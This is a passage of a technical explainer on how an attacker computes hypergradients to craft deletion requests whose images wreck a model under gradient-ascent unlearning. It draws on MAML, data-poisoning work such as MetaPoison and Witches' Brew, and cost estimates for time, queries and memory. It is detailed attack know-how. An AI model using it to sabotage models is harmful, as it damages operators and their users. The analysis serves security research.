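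In the worked example, s = x(θx − y)a. Its derivative with respect to θ is x²a, the one-parameter version of H_ta, and its derivative with respect to x is (2θx − y)a. These are the two products in the two-step calculation.

The standard reference for HVPs is Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, which starts from the fact that the Hessian describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move. For a small number r,

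Ha ≈ [∇L(θ + ra) − ∇L(θ)]/r

This approximation needs only two gradients, but r is hard to choose. A large r makes the approximation poor, while a small r loses numerical precision because the two gradients being subtracted are nearly equal. Pearlmutter takes the limit as r goes to zero and applies the rules of differentiation to each line of the program that computes the gradient. This gives the exact product, apart from ordinary rounding, and takes about as much computation as a gradient. Pearlmutter credits Paul Werbos's 1988 work for the version that backpropagates from the dot product.

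*How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues, 2024), an ICLR Blogposts tutorial, uses code to compare three ways to do this in modern software. Forward-over-reverse computes the gradient by backpropagation and tracks its change in the direction a, as Pearlmutter did. Reverse-over-reverse backpropagates twice, the second time from the dot product s. Reverse-over-forward relies on s also being the rate at which the loss changes when the parameters move along a. Forward mode can compute this rate alongside the loss, without the full gradient, and a single backpropagation then gives the product.

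All three methods also work for the mixed-derivative product. The two that end with a backward pass from s need only differentiate s with respect to the pixels. Forward-over-reverse computes ∇_XL_f by backpropagation and tracks how it changes as the parameters move along a, which is the second form of the one-step hypergradient given above.

Forward mode is less suitable for the unlearning run as a whole. Franceschi and colleagues give a forward version of their 2017 recursion that carries the derivative of every parameter with respect to every outer variable from one step to the next. This works well when the outer variables are a few training settings, such as a learning rate and a momentum. With 307,200 pixels, the attacker would again have to handle the matrix of over 13 terabytes or make one pass per pixel. The backward recursion avoids this, but it needs the parameters θ_t from every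 step because it evaluates each Hessian at them.

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, had already applied such a backward recursion to training images. They started from ten blank images, each with a different digit as its fixed label, and changed the pixels so that a model trained on them would do well on 10,000 validation examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The gradient requires products of a vector with the Hessian and with the mixed derivatives, and they computed both by backpropagating from the dot product of the training gradient with that vector. The forget-set attack uses the same calculation, but its inner optimisation is gradient ascent and its outer optimisation maximises a loss.

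Influence-function unlearning, with its update θ1 = θ0 + H⁻¹G(X), would need one more operation. If the operator computes the retain Hessian H from genuine data, only the forget gradient G depends on X, and the chain rule gives

∇g(X) = ∇_X⟨G(X), H⁻¹v⟩

The attacker would have to solve Hz = v once and then compute an ordinary mixed-derivative product. Iterative solvers can solve this system using only Hessian-vector products. For deep networks, *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (Rahimi, 2026) describes an exact method that also avoids storing H or its inverse, and whose time and storage grow linearly with the number of layers. Computing the derivative is therefore not an obstacle, in principle, to attacking this kind of unlearning.

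### The white-box algorithm

Huang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 uses the hypergradient to carry out the pixel search described earlier. The attacker chooses a step size η_adv and a number of rounds T_adv. In each round, the attacker simulates unlearning from θ0 on the current images, differentiates the resulting retain loss with respect to the pixels, and adds η_adv times this hypergradient to the images.

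In the one-parameter example with a single unlearning step and η_adv = 1, the first round changes x from 1 to 1.0075. This raises the retain loss after unlearning from 0.00125 to about 0.00131. The next round computes a new hypergradient at x = 1.0075.

If the software records the whole simulated run as one computation, backpropagation from the retain loss produces the vectors a_t, so the attacker doesn't have to program the backward recursion by hand. A standard training program doesn't allow this, because its optimiser overwrites the old parameters at each step and doesn't record the update for later differentiation. Huang and colleagues therefore used *higher*, a PyTorch library that keeps the updates differentiable. MAML, an earlier meta-learning method, also differentiates through training steps to find good starting parameters.

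Huang and colleagues found that larger forget sets typically required a larger search step size, η_adv, and more search steps. One possible reason is that GA averages the forget loss over m images, so the hypergradient for each image in the one-step formula contains a factor of 1/m. If v and the images' individual derivatives are about the same size in both cases, each image in a set of 100 moves only a tenth as far per search step as it would in a set of ten. A larger η_adv can compensate for this.

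### Momentum, weight decay and steps without a derivative

The operator's optimiser may do more than add the current gradient. Huang and colleagues ran unlearning with a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Momentum carries part of the previous update over to the next one. In PyTorch's convention, with the signs written for ascent, the steps are

m_{t+1} = μm_t + ∇_θL_f(θ_t; X) − ρθ_t

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + ηm_{t+1}

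where m is the velocity, which starts at zero, μ the momentum and ρ the weight decay. The state of the run now consists of both θ and m, so the backward pass needs a second vector. Let c_t be the gradient of the final retain loss with respect to m_t. The recursion starts from a_T = ∇L_r(θ_T) and c_T = ηa_T, then continues with

a_t = a_{t+1} + (H_t − ρI)c_{t+1}

c_t = ηa_t + μc_{t+1}

Each step contributes ∇_X⟨∇_θL_f(θ_t; X), c_{t+1}⟩ to the hypergradient. Setting μ and ρ to zero gives c_t = ηa_t and restores the earlier recursion.

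A momentum of 0.9 roughly doubles the hypergradient in the two-step example. The velocity after the second step is 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.55 = 1, so θ2 is 1.15 instead of 1.105. The backward pass gives c_2 = 0.015, a_1 = 0.165 and c_1 = 0.03, so the hypergradient is 1.6 · 0.015 + 1.5 · 0.03 = 0.069.

In a one-step run, momentum has no effect if the software adds each new gradient to the velocity unscaled, because there is no previous velocity. Maclaurin and colleagues instead multiply each new gradient by one minus the momentum, so with the same settings their first step would be only a tenth as long. Weight decay shrinks θ0 slightly, which changes θ1 and v but not the one-step formula.

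ResNet-18 also has state in its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using averages over the batch. During training, these layers update running averages for later use. If the operator runs unlearning in training mode, the submitted images can affect the final model through these running averages as well as through the parameters, so a complete hypergradient has to include both effects.

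All of this assumes that the steps have derivatives, which isn't quite true for the networks in the experiments. ResNet-18 uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A GA step contains this slope, so θ1 can jump slightly when a pixel change switches one of the network's units on or off. Automatic differentiation gives the correct slope of g between these jumps but misses the jumps. A search step that crosses many of them may therefore raise the retain loss by more or less than the hypergradient predicts. The success of the published attacks suggests that this isn't a serious problem in practice.

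Rounding is worse for the gradient calculation because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. An image file with 256 levels per colour can't store the tiny changes that a search may produce. The attacker can ignore rounding during the search, round the finished images and then test privately whether they still do damage. The same problem arises if the operator replaces each submitted image with the closest stored one. A small pixel change usually doesn't change which stored image is closest, so the hypergradient is zero even though a different stored image might be harmful.

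Huang and colleagues suggest testing their findings on "non-differentiable methods such as task vectors". A task vector is the change in parameters that results from training a copy of the model on particular data. To unlearn the data, the operator subtracts a multiple of this change from the original parameters. It isn't clear why this should count as non-differentiable. The training consists of gradient steps, and the subtraction is linear. With a single plain training step, the copy moves by −η∇L_f, and subtracting α times this movement gives

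θ1 = θ0 + αη∇L_f(θ0; X)

which is a GA step with learning rate αη. With many training steps, the backward calculation is longer and needs more memory, but every step still has a derivative. That does not mean the attack would succeed, since the factor for each training step is I − ηH_t and tends to damp the effect of early steps.

### Large gradients and curved directions

A second-order expansion suggests which forget sets do the most damage. Let u = ∇_θL_f(θ0; X) be the forget gradient and H_r the Hessian of the retain loss at θ0. After one GA step, the retain loss is approximately

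L_r(θ0 + ηu) ≈ L_r(θ0) + η⟨∇L_r(θ0), u⟩ + ½η²uᵀH_r u

where uᵀH_r u is the dot product of u with H_r u. What follows is reasoning from this formula, and Huang and colleagues do not test it.

In a well-trained model, ∇L_r(θ0) is close to zero, so the middle term starts small and the last term matters most. The last term quadruples when the length of u doubles. It also depends on the curvature in the direction of u, which is how quickly the retain loss bends upwards as the parameters move that way. The search therefore favours images with large forget gradients in directions of high curvature, because a large gradient in a flat direction moves the parameters a long way without much effect on the retain loss.

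For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues used η = 0.02, which makes ½η² equal to 0.0002. A model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.3, and raising the retain loss by that much would require uᵀH_r u to be about 11,500. A forget gradient of length 10 would do this if the curvature in its direction were 115. If the curvature were 1, the gradient would need a length of about 107. These figures only illustrate the trade-off between length and curvature, because the expansion may be inaccurate for such a large change in loss.

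Changing the pixels can make u much longer. In the two-class case described earlier, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits grows about a hundredfold when the probability of the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.01. If nothing else changed, u would grow by the same factor and the quadratic term by a factor of about 10,000. The search may therefore produce adversarial examples as a by-product, because one way to get a large forget gradient is to alter the images so that the original model misclassifies them.

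The same reasoning implies that a perfectly fitted forget set is a bad starting point. If u and ∇L_r(θ0) are both zero, the unlearning step doesn't move the parameters, and v and the hypergradient are also zero. In the worked example, this happens at x = 1 if y is 1 instead of 0.5. The retain loss after unlearning is then zero, its lowest possible value, but gradient ascent doesn't change x. A small random change to x is enough to start the search. Real networks rarely have a loss of exactly zero under cross-entropy, but very confident predictions may still make the first steps slow.

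The expansion is consistent with Huang and colleagues' conjecture that small pixel changes cause much larger gradient changes, but it also requires u to change in a direction where the retain loss is sensitive. A single HVP gives uᵀH_r u, so one could measure both this value and the length of u before and after an attack. If the length grew but the curvature along u, uᵀH_r u/‖u‖², did not, their conjecture would account for most of the effect. If the curvature also grew, the search would be finding sensitive directions as well. Their paper reports accuracy losses but neither quantity.

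The preference for high curvature belongs to GA, because GA multiplies the forget gradient by the same learning rate in every direction. An inverse-Hessian update divides by the curvature instead. Let G_0 be the total gradient of the genuine forget set and G that of the altered one. If the total retain loss is quadratic with positive curvature everywhere, and θ0 minimises the loss on the full training set, the altered request leaves the retain loss above its minimum by

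½(G − G_0)ᵀH⁻¹(G − G_0)

For a given change in the gradient, this excess is largest where the retain loss is flattest. A forget set that an attacker optimises against GA may therefore do much less harm to an operator who uses influence functions, and the attacker would have to repeat the search with the influence-function update in g.

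## What meta-learning contributes and which shortcuts carry over

Huang and colleagues took the idea of differentiating through an update from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML for few-shot learning, in which a model has to learn a new task from a handful of examples. MAML looks for starting parameters θ from which one or a few ordinary training steps lead to a low loss on many different tasks. Each task has a small training batch A and a separate test batch B. With one training step, the problem is to

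minimise Σ L_B(θ − α∇L_A(θ)) over θ, summed over tasks

where α is the learning rate of the training step.

One test task was to fit a sine wave of unknown height and phase from a few points. Over all phases, the waves average out to a flat line, so a network trained on all of them at once learns little more than that line. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) reports that the network MAML finds also outputs a nearly flat line at first, but its internal features allow a short training run on ten points to turn that output into the right wave.

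For a single task, let θ1 be the parameters after the training step and v = ∇L_B(θ1). The gradient with respect to the starting parameters is

(I − αH_A)v

where H_A is the Hessian of the training loss at θ. This is the vector a_0 from the backward recursion, with a minus sign because MAML trains by descent. The forget-set calculation uses a_1 to a_T but never a_0, because the attacker can't change the starting parameters. So both methods go backwards through a run of gradient steps, but MAML wants the derivative at its start and the attacker wants what the images contribute along the way.

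Huang and colleagues used the software *higher*, which covers both cases. *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (Grefenstette, Amos and colleagues, 2019), which introduced *higher*, allows the outer variables to be starting parameters, optimiser settings or anything else that enters the training loss. It requires the outer loss and the optimiser's steps to be differentiable, and the inner gradient to depend smoothly on any outer variable that acts through the loss. GA on images meets these conditions, apart from the kinks in ReLU. *higher* patches an existing PyTorch model so that it accepts parameters from outside, and replaces its optimiser with a differentiable copy. An attacker can therefore simulate unlearning on the operator's architecture without rewriting the model.

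### Why the first-order shortcut returns zero

Second derivatives require extra computation, and Finn and colleagues tried leaving them out. Nichol and colleagues describe this first-order MAML as treating every inner gradient as a constant. The final parameters are the starting parameters plus a sum of steps. If the steps are constant, moving the start by some amount moves the end by the same amount, so the gradient is v.

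Omitting second derivatives, as first-order MAML does, had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. On MiniImagenet, a collection of small photographs, with five classes and one training example per class, first-order MAML reached 48.07% accuracy and full MAML 48.70%, with margins of error of nearly two points. With five examples per class, the figures were 63.15% and 63.11%. Omitting the second derivatives made the network computation about 33% faster.

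Finn and colleagues suggest as a partial explanation that ReLU networks are almost linear locally, so many second derivatives are close to zero. Nichol and colleagues show that v also contains some curvature information, because it is the gradient after the training step. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two batches at the starting point, and H_A and H_B their Hessians there, then for small α

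full MAML: g_B − αH_B g_A − αH_A g_B

first-order MAML: g_B − αH_B g_A

When A and B are random batches from the same task, the two curvature terms are equal on average. The shortcut therefore keeps all of the main term and, on average, half of the correction. It still has a bias, which *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes as irreducible.

None of this helps with forget inputs. In θ1 = θ0 + η∇L_f(θ0; X), the images X appear only inside the gradient. If the attacker treats that gradient as a constant, θ1 no longer depends on X, and the hypergradient is zero for every pixel. Taking more unlearning steps doesn't change this, because every step has the same form.

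In the one-step version of the worked example, the derivative of the retain loss with respect to the starting parameter is 0.055, and the shortcut gives 0.05, which is close enough to be useful. But the derivative with respect to the input x is 0.0075, and the shortcut gives 0.

Near-linearity is no excuse for dropping the mixed derivative either. In the linear model that unlearning turns upside down, the loss on an example is −y(h·x). Its Hessian with respect to h is zero, so first-order MAML would be exact. But the parameter gradient is −y·x, which changes whenever x does. If the attacker measures damage by the same loss, added up over the retain set, the hypergradient for a forget input is

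y · Σ_retain y·x

This is the input's label times the predictor that training on the retain set alone would produce. The shift in Huang and colleagues' proof has nearly the same form, but it uses the predictor learned from the whole training set. A single hypergradient therefore suggests an attack much like the one in the proof, while the first-order shortcut suggests no attack.

More generally, the shortcut needs an outer variable that also appears outside the inner gradient. Starting parameters and learning rates both do, since the derivative of η∇L_f with respect to the learning rate η is ∇L_f. Fan and colleagues use a sign-based form of unrolling, and their outer objective contains the selection weights directly, so part of the derivative would remain there too.

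Reptile, a related first-order method from Nichol and colleagues, doesn't carry over. It trains on a task for several steps and then moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the trained ones. Its update is based on the difference between the two sets of parameters, which can't be used to work out how to change an image.

A milder shortcut keeps the mixed-derivative products and drops only the Hessians H_t. All the vectors a_t then equal v = ∇L_r(θ_T), and the hypergradient becomes approximately

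η Σ ∇_X⟨∇_θL_f(θ_t; X), v⟩, summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

The shortcut is exact for one step. In the two-step example, it gives 0.03255 instead of 0.034125. It can be far off in long GA runs because it ignores how GA amplifies the effect of the early steps. It also saves less computation than it might seem to, since a single backward pass can return both kinds of product.

### Poisoning through unrolled training

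MAML inspired the attack, but the method is closer to earlier work on data poisoning, which had already optimised training inputs by differentiating through training. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues altered training examples to maximise the loss on clean validation data. They replaced full training with T gradient steps and worked backwards through them, using a mixed-derivative product and a Hessian-vector product at each step. The forget-set calculation is the same except for the sign of the inner steps.

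Their experiments were small. In one, they trained spam filters on 100 emails and unrolled 200 steps for a neural network with ten hidden units. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, error rates rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for the network. They optimised one poisoning example at a time, starting from copies of training examples with the labels flipped, whereas Huang and colleagues' altered images keep their original labels.

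Muñoz-González and colleagues' backward loop differs slightly from the exact chain rule. For the step from w_{t−1} to w_t, both products should use the parameters w_{t−1}, but the loop uses w_t. It then estimates w_{t−1} from the gradient at w_t. This makes little difference once training has nearly converged, because successive parameters are almost equal. In a GA run, successive parameters can move further apart with every step. Adapted to ascent, the same loop would give about 0.0363 in the two-step example, which is 6% too high.

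Three years later, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, made the approach work on deep networks trained from scratch. (This is W. Ronny Huang, not the Yangsibo Huang of *Unlearn and Burn*.) The attacker slightly alters a small fraction of the training images, without changing their labels, so that the trained network gives one particular test image a label the attacker chose.

This attacker doesn't know the victim's random starting parameters or the order of the batches. When W. Ronny Huang and colleagues optimised the images on a single network, the images overfitted to that network at that stage of training and failed on new networks. They therefore used 24 networks at different stages of training, simulated two more training steps on each, and averaged the resulting losses. After a set number of epochs, they restarted each network from new random parameters.

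A white-box attacker who submits a deletion request avoids most of these problems. The attacker knows the starting parameters θ0, and the operator might take only one step from them. The forget set only has to harm this model, so overfitting to θ0 matters only if the attacker wants to reuse the set on another model.

The MetaPoison paper calls its method "first-order", which could mislead readers who know the term from MAML. The method backpropagates through both training steps, so it uses second derivatives. If it treated the inner gradients as constants, the gradient with respect to the poisoned images would be zero, for the same reason it would be for forget inputs.

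### Truncated unrolling

Two steps is a very short unroll. Muñoz-González and colleagues unrolled 60 to 200 steps, and W. Ronny Huang and colleagues estimate that unrolling their whole training run would take about 100,000. Huang and colleagues defend the short unroll partly by citing a proof that, under mild conditions, the approximation error shrinks exponentially as the number of unrolled steps grows. They also argue that numerical errors build up over long unrolls, and that a short one makes the poisons less specific to one network.

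This truncation assumes that the omitted steps barely affect the gradient. That assumption is often plausible in ordinary training, which tends to shrink early differences, but it is not plausible in GA.

An example is a 50-step run along one direction, where every step makes the same direct contribution and the curvature term stays at 0.1. In training, each later step multiplies the earlier contributions by 0.9, and the last ten steps account for about 65% of the hypergradient. In GA, the multiplier is 1.1 and the last ten steps account for only about 1.4%, so an attacker who differentiated through only those steps would miss nearly all of the hypergradient.

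Truncation is worse when a request is split into batches. With 200 images in batches of 128 and 72, keeping only the last step would give the first 128 a hypergradient of zero. If the request fits into one batch, there is nothing to truncate. Truncation is more reasonable for GA_GDR because the Hessian of the retain loss can counteract the amplification, but the attacker would have to check this for the particular model.

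### Differentiating at a stationary point

Older poisoning attacks avoided unrolling by using implicit differentiation, which is possible when the attacker has an exact solution of the inner problem. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, notes that early bilevel attacks on classical models needed such a solution.

Suppose that training ends at parameters θ* where the gradient ∇_θL(θ*; X) is zero. If the attacker changes X slightly, θ* has to move so that the gradient stays zero. This condition alone determines the movement, whatever path the training took, and the derivative of the outer objective is

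∇g(X) = −∇_X⟨∇_θL(θ*; X), H⁻¹v⟩

where H is the Hessian of the training loss at θ* and v the gradient of the outer loss there. In the poisoning papers that Muñoz-González and colleagues review, the training losses were convex, which means that every stationary point is a global minimum. Inverting H directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. An iterative solver such as conjugate gradients can find H⁻¹v from Hessian-vector products instead, but the training run must still end very close to a stationary point. Muñoz-González and colleagues judged this impractical for neural networks, which is why they turned to unrolling.

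For GA, the formula can give the wrong sign as well as an imprecise value, because the run moves away from the minimum of the forget loss and the operator stops it while the forget gradient is still far from zero. After one step in the worked example, θ1 = 1.05. The mixed derivative there is 1.6, the Hessian is 1 and v is 0.05, so the formula gives −0.08. The correct value is +0.0075, so an attacker who followed the formula would repair the model instead of damaging it.

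Implicit differentiation gives the wrong sign because it assumes that the model moves with the stationary point. The only stationary point in the example is θ = y/x = 0.5, where the model fits the forget example perfectly, and increasing x lowers this point. Gradient ascent instead increases θ, moving it away from the stationary point, and a larger x makes that increase larger.

Influence-function unlearning also involves an inverse Hessian, but it is part of the operator's own update, θ1 = θ0 + H⁻¹G(X). The attacker can differentiate this formula directly, whether or not θ1 is a stationary point of any objective. The earlier result, ∇_X⟨G(X), H⁻¹v⟩, assumes that H doesn't depend on the submitted images. If the operator instead computes the retain Hessian by subtracting the forget set's Hessian from a stored total, the submitted images also change H, which adds a term with third derivatives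 to the gradient. If the operator approximates H⁻¹G with a few solver iterations, the attacker can again differentiate through a finite number of steps.

### Matching one gradient to another

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) poisons training data without simulating any training. Like MetaPoison, it aims to make a model assign a wrong label to a chosen image. The attack takes one trained network, keeps its parameters fixed, and computes the gradient that would teach it the wrong label. It then alters the poison images until their combined training gradient points in nearly the same direction. The cosine between the two gradients measures their alignment, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

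Each search step differentiates one parameter gradient with respect to the images, which is a mixed-derivative product. Although the problem no longer has a second level, the attack worked better than MetaPoison on CIFAR-10. With 1% of the training images altered, it succeeded in 90% of trials against a ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, Geiping and colleagues needed less than four GPU hours and estimated that MetaPoison would have taken more than 500 GPU days.

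Geiping and colleagues prove that each training step lowers the loss on the wrong label if the two gradients are sufficiently aligned at that step and the step is short enough. However, they optimise the alignment for one set of parameters, while the victim's training passes through many others, so alignment isn't guaranteed at every step. In their experiments, it stayed positive throughout training.

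In one respect, GA suits this method better than training does. If the operator takes a single step, the alignment has to hold only at θ0, which a white-box attacker knows. Because GA moves the parameters along the forget gradient, an attacker who wants general damage would align that gradient with ∇L_r(θ0). This alignment objective is closely related to the hypergradient. Replacing v = ∇L_r(θ1) with ∇L_r(θ0) in the one-step formula gives the gradient of η⟨∇_θL_f(θ0; X), ∇L_r(θ0)⟩, an inner product that measures the same alignment without dividing by the lengths of the two gradients.

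But in a well-trained model ∇L_r(θ0) is close to zero, so its direction poorly predicts where the retain loss will rise after a large step. In the worked example it is exactly zero, so the cosine is undefined. In the second-order expansion, most of the damage seemed to come from curvature, which alignment at θ0 doesn't measure. The cosine also doesn't depend on gradient length, so two forget gradients that point the same way get the same score even if one moves the parameters ten times as far. This matters more in one-step unlearning than in poisoning, where the victim takes thousands of steps.

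Alignment looks more promising if the attacker wants one particular image to receive a wrong label. The loss for that label has a large gradient at θ0, because the original model assigns high probability to the correct label. The attacker would match the forget gradient to the negative of this gradient, since GA adds the forget gradient instead of subtracting it. If the operator takes one step, alignment would save only a modest amount of computation, because the exact hypergradient also needs only one mixed-derivative product. The attacker would just avoid simulating the update and computing a new v in each round of the search.

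| Method | Assumption | Fit to GA |
|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling | The attacker can reproduce every step | Exact for smooth steps |
| First-order MAML | The outer variable also acts outside the inner gradient | Fails: gives zero for forget inputs |
| Dropping only H_t | Curvature has little effect over the run | Exact for one step, potentially poor for long runs |
| Truncated unrolling | Early steps matter little | Poor for plain GA, possibly usable with a strong retain term |
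| Implicit differentiation | The run ends at a stationary point | Invalid: can give the wrong sign |
| Gradient alignment | Steps are short and the gradient to match is not close to zero | Weak for general damage, more plausible for a chosen wrong label |
| Differentiating an inverse-Hessian update | The operator makes one calculated jump | Does not apply to GA, but suits influence-function unlearning |

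## The cost in time, memory and queries

Full unrolling gives the exact hypergradient for smooth GA steps, but the attacker must recompute it in every round of the search. For the one-step updates in the published attacks, a whole search takes minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU). For long unlearning runs on large models, memory is the main obstacle.

### One round of the search

Each round computes one forget gradient per unlearning step in the simulated run, one retain gradient at the end of that run, and one backward product per step. The backward product consists of the mixed-derivative product and, where the step requires it, a Hessian-vector product (HVP).

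In their ICLR Blogposts tutorial on HVPs, Dagréou and colleagues compared how long an HVP and a gradient take on an A100 GPU. They tested a ResNet-34 and two transformers, ViT for images and BERT for text. In JAX, a numerical library from Google, a complete HVP took two to three times as long as a gradient. PyTorch gave similar results for the ResNet, but only after they removed its batch-normalisation layers, which slowed the computation and exhausted the memory. For the two transformers, an HVP in PyTorch took four to five times as long as a gradient. Their rule of thumb is that an HVP takes two to four times as long as a gradient and uses two to three times as much memory.

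These multiples include the gradient itself. The simulated unlearning has already computed the forget gradient, so if the software has kept the record of that computation, the attacker only has to compute the rest. Assuming that a mixed-derivative product takes about as much compute as an HVP, a round against a one-step update takes the equivalent of two to four forget gradients, plus one retain gradient.

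The retain gradient may well take longer to compute, since the request contains at most 100 images and CIFAR-10's retain set has nearly 50,000. The attacker can save time by estimating the retain loss on a sample. Huang and colleagues presumably did so, because their white-box search took about 0.07 seconds per round on CIFAR-10, and covering the full retain set in that time would require processing some 700,000 images a second.

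### Published running times

Huang and colleagues report the following average times for 1,000 rounds on an A100, in GPU-seconds:

| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 553 | 808 | 945 |
| 20 | 71 | 545 | 795 | 1,053 |
| 50 | 71 | 549 | 1,095 | 1,497 |
| 100 | 72 | 550 | 1,758 | 2,200 |

On CIFAR-10, the size of the request doesn't affect the running time, so most of that time must go to steps that don't depend on the number of images requested. On ImageNet, where the images and the network (a ResNeXt-50) are larger, requesting ten times as many images roughly doubles the time. The black-box attack takes nearly eight times as long as the white-box attack on CIFAR-10 but at most 1.4 times as long on ImageNet. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

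Each figure is for one search with one setting, but the accuracy drops in the paper are the largest found over a grid of settings. The white-box grid has at least 30 combinations, made up of six step sizes η_adv, from 0.1 to 5, and five numbers of rounds, up to 5,000. An attacker can cover them with six searches of 5,000 rounds, one for each step size, because each search also produces the results for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 rounds. At the published speeds, these 30,000 rounds take about 36 minutes for a CIFAR-10 forget set and 15 hours for 100 ImageNet images.

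The black-box grid is much larger because it also varies the number of candidate forget sets that the attacker keeps (one to three) and the number of updates tried on each per round (one to five on CIFAR-10, one to three on ImageNet). This multiplies the number of settings by 15 on CIFAR-10 and by 9 on ImageNet. Some settings also take more work than others. Three candidates with five updates each take about 15 times as much work per round as one candidate with one update. If time grows in proportion to work, the full CIFAR-10 grid takes 90 times as long as its fastest setting, or about 17 GPU-days for a single forget set.

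Even so, computing time would not stop a determined attacker in either setting.

### Queries to someone else's model

A black-box attacker may be unable to get the loss values needed to estimate the hypergradient. Each two-sided estimate compares the retain loss after two unlearning runs, one with the images shifted in a random direction and one with them shifted in the opposite direction. With five estimates per round, 1,000 rounds take 10,000 unlearning runs.

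That number is a minimum, because the attack also has to score the updated images to decide which candidates to keep. This takes another run per update, which brings the total to 11,000. With three candidates, three updates each and 5,000 rounds, the total is 495,000. Only the ImageNet version of the algorithm includes the averaging over five estimates, although Huang and colleagues list it for both sets of timings. Without it, the CIFAR-10 setting with the fewest runs would need about 3,000.

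Huang and colleagues could make these queries because they ran the unlearning themselves. A deletion service that carries out each request permanently doesn't allow trial runs. Even if a service allowed them, 10,000 trials at one a minute would take a week, and the operator would notice thousands of near-identical requests from one person.

An attacker is more likely to use a substitute model. They train a similar model on similar data, run the white-box search on it and submit only the finished forget set, so they send the real model one request instead of 10,000 queries. For CIFAR-10, this adds one training run, which took 50 epochs in Huang and colleagues' test. The attacker can't be sure the forget set will work, because they have never queried the real model. In that test, small forget sets transferred much better than large ones.

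### Why long runs need so much memory

All the white-box timings above are for a single unlearning step, so they say little about an operator who takes 100 steps.

An ordinary unlearning run overwrites the parameters at each step, so 100 steps need no more memory than one. The backward pass, however, needs the parameters from every step, as well as the activations, the intermediate values the network computes between the images and the loss. If the software records the whole run as one computation, the memory needed for both grows in proportion to the number of steps.

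The standard remedy is gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by repeating some computation. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, which keeps the parameters and optimiser state from every step but discards the activations, then recomputes them one step at a time during the backward pass. It therefore holds one set of activations at a time instead of T. This saves a lot because activations typically take up much more room than parameters.

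For a large model, the parameters alone can still be too much to store. One copy of a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes 14 GB, so the copies from 100 steps take 1.4 TB. If the attacker keeps only every tenth copy, the 10 checkpoints take 140 GB. To go backwards through a segment of ten steps, the attacker reruns the unlearning from its checkpoint to rebuild the nine copies in between, which temporarily takes up to another 126 GB.

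The table compares the options for these 100 steps. Times are in units of one forget gradient and exclude the retain gradient. A backward product counts as two to four units.

| What the attacker keeps | Memory for parameters | Activations in memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.4 TB | 100 steps | 200–400 gradients |
| Parameters from every step | 1.4 TB | 1 step | 300–500 gradients |
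| Parameters from every tenth step | 140 GB, plus up to 126 GB | 1 step | 390–590 gradients |

Going from the second option to the third cuts the parameter memory by about four-fifths and adds only 18–30% to the time. If the operator uses momentum, each checkpoint must also include the velocity, since the attacker can't restart the run without it. This nearly doubles the 140 GB. The rerun must also repeat the original steps exactly, including any random choice of retain batches.

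Plain GA tends to ruin the model within tens of steps, so an attacker is more likely to need such a long unroll against GA_GDR.

### Recent methods for longer runs and larger models

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that uses checkpoints at several levels. REPLAY splits a training run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, splitting it the same way, and repeats this until it has k consecutive states in memory. After going backwards through those states, it deletes them and rebuilds the ones before them. For T steps, REPLAY stores at most about k·log_k(T) states and performs the equivalent of 1 + log_k(T) complete runs.

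With 1,000 steps and k = 10, the method needs 30 states and four runs. The 7-billion-parameter model would need 420 GB for its parameters instead of 14 TB. Setting k = 2 would reduce this to about 280 GB but require 11 runs.

An alternative is to run the optimiser backwards instead of storing intermediate states, as Maclaurin and colleagues did in 2015. Engstrom and colleagues point out that plain gradient steps without momentum can't be reversed, and that reversing causes problems with numerical precision. Huang and colleagues used momentum of 0.9, which makes reversal possible in principle. But each backward step divides the velocity, including any rounding error, by 0.9, so an early error would be about 38,000 times as large after 100 steps.

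Engstrom and colleagues computed exact hypergradients for models with up to 2 billion parameters. However, for the largest language model, Gemma-2B, they trained only a LoRA, a small set of added parameters, and kept the original parameters fixed. This makes the stored states far smaller than full copies of the model. If an operator unlearns by training a LoRA, long unrolls would likewise take an attacker little memory.

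REPLAY limits the number of stored states but doesn't reduce the memory needed for activations within a step. Kemaev and colleagues' MixFlow-MG reduces that memory. Standard software computes second-derivative products by backpropagating twice, and has to store values from the first backward pass for use in the second. MixFlow-MG avoids storing those values by using the forward-over-reverse order. Dagréou and colleagues had found that JAX's compiler removed the memory differences between these orders for a single Hessian-vector product, but it did not remove them in Kemaev and colleagues' tests on complete unrolled runs.

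One test used a language model with 489 million parameters, which take up about 2 GB as 32-bit numbers. The standard method needed 180 GB of GPU memory with checkpointing both between steps and inside the network. Changing the order of differentiation reduced this only to 175 GB, and saving the inner gradients instead of recomputing them didn't help by itself. The two changes together reduced it to 55 GB, which fits on one 80 GB H100. Across the main experiments, computing time fell by up to 25%, with a median of 12%.

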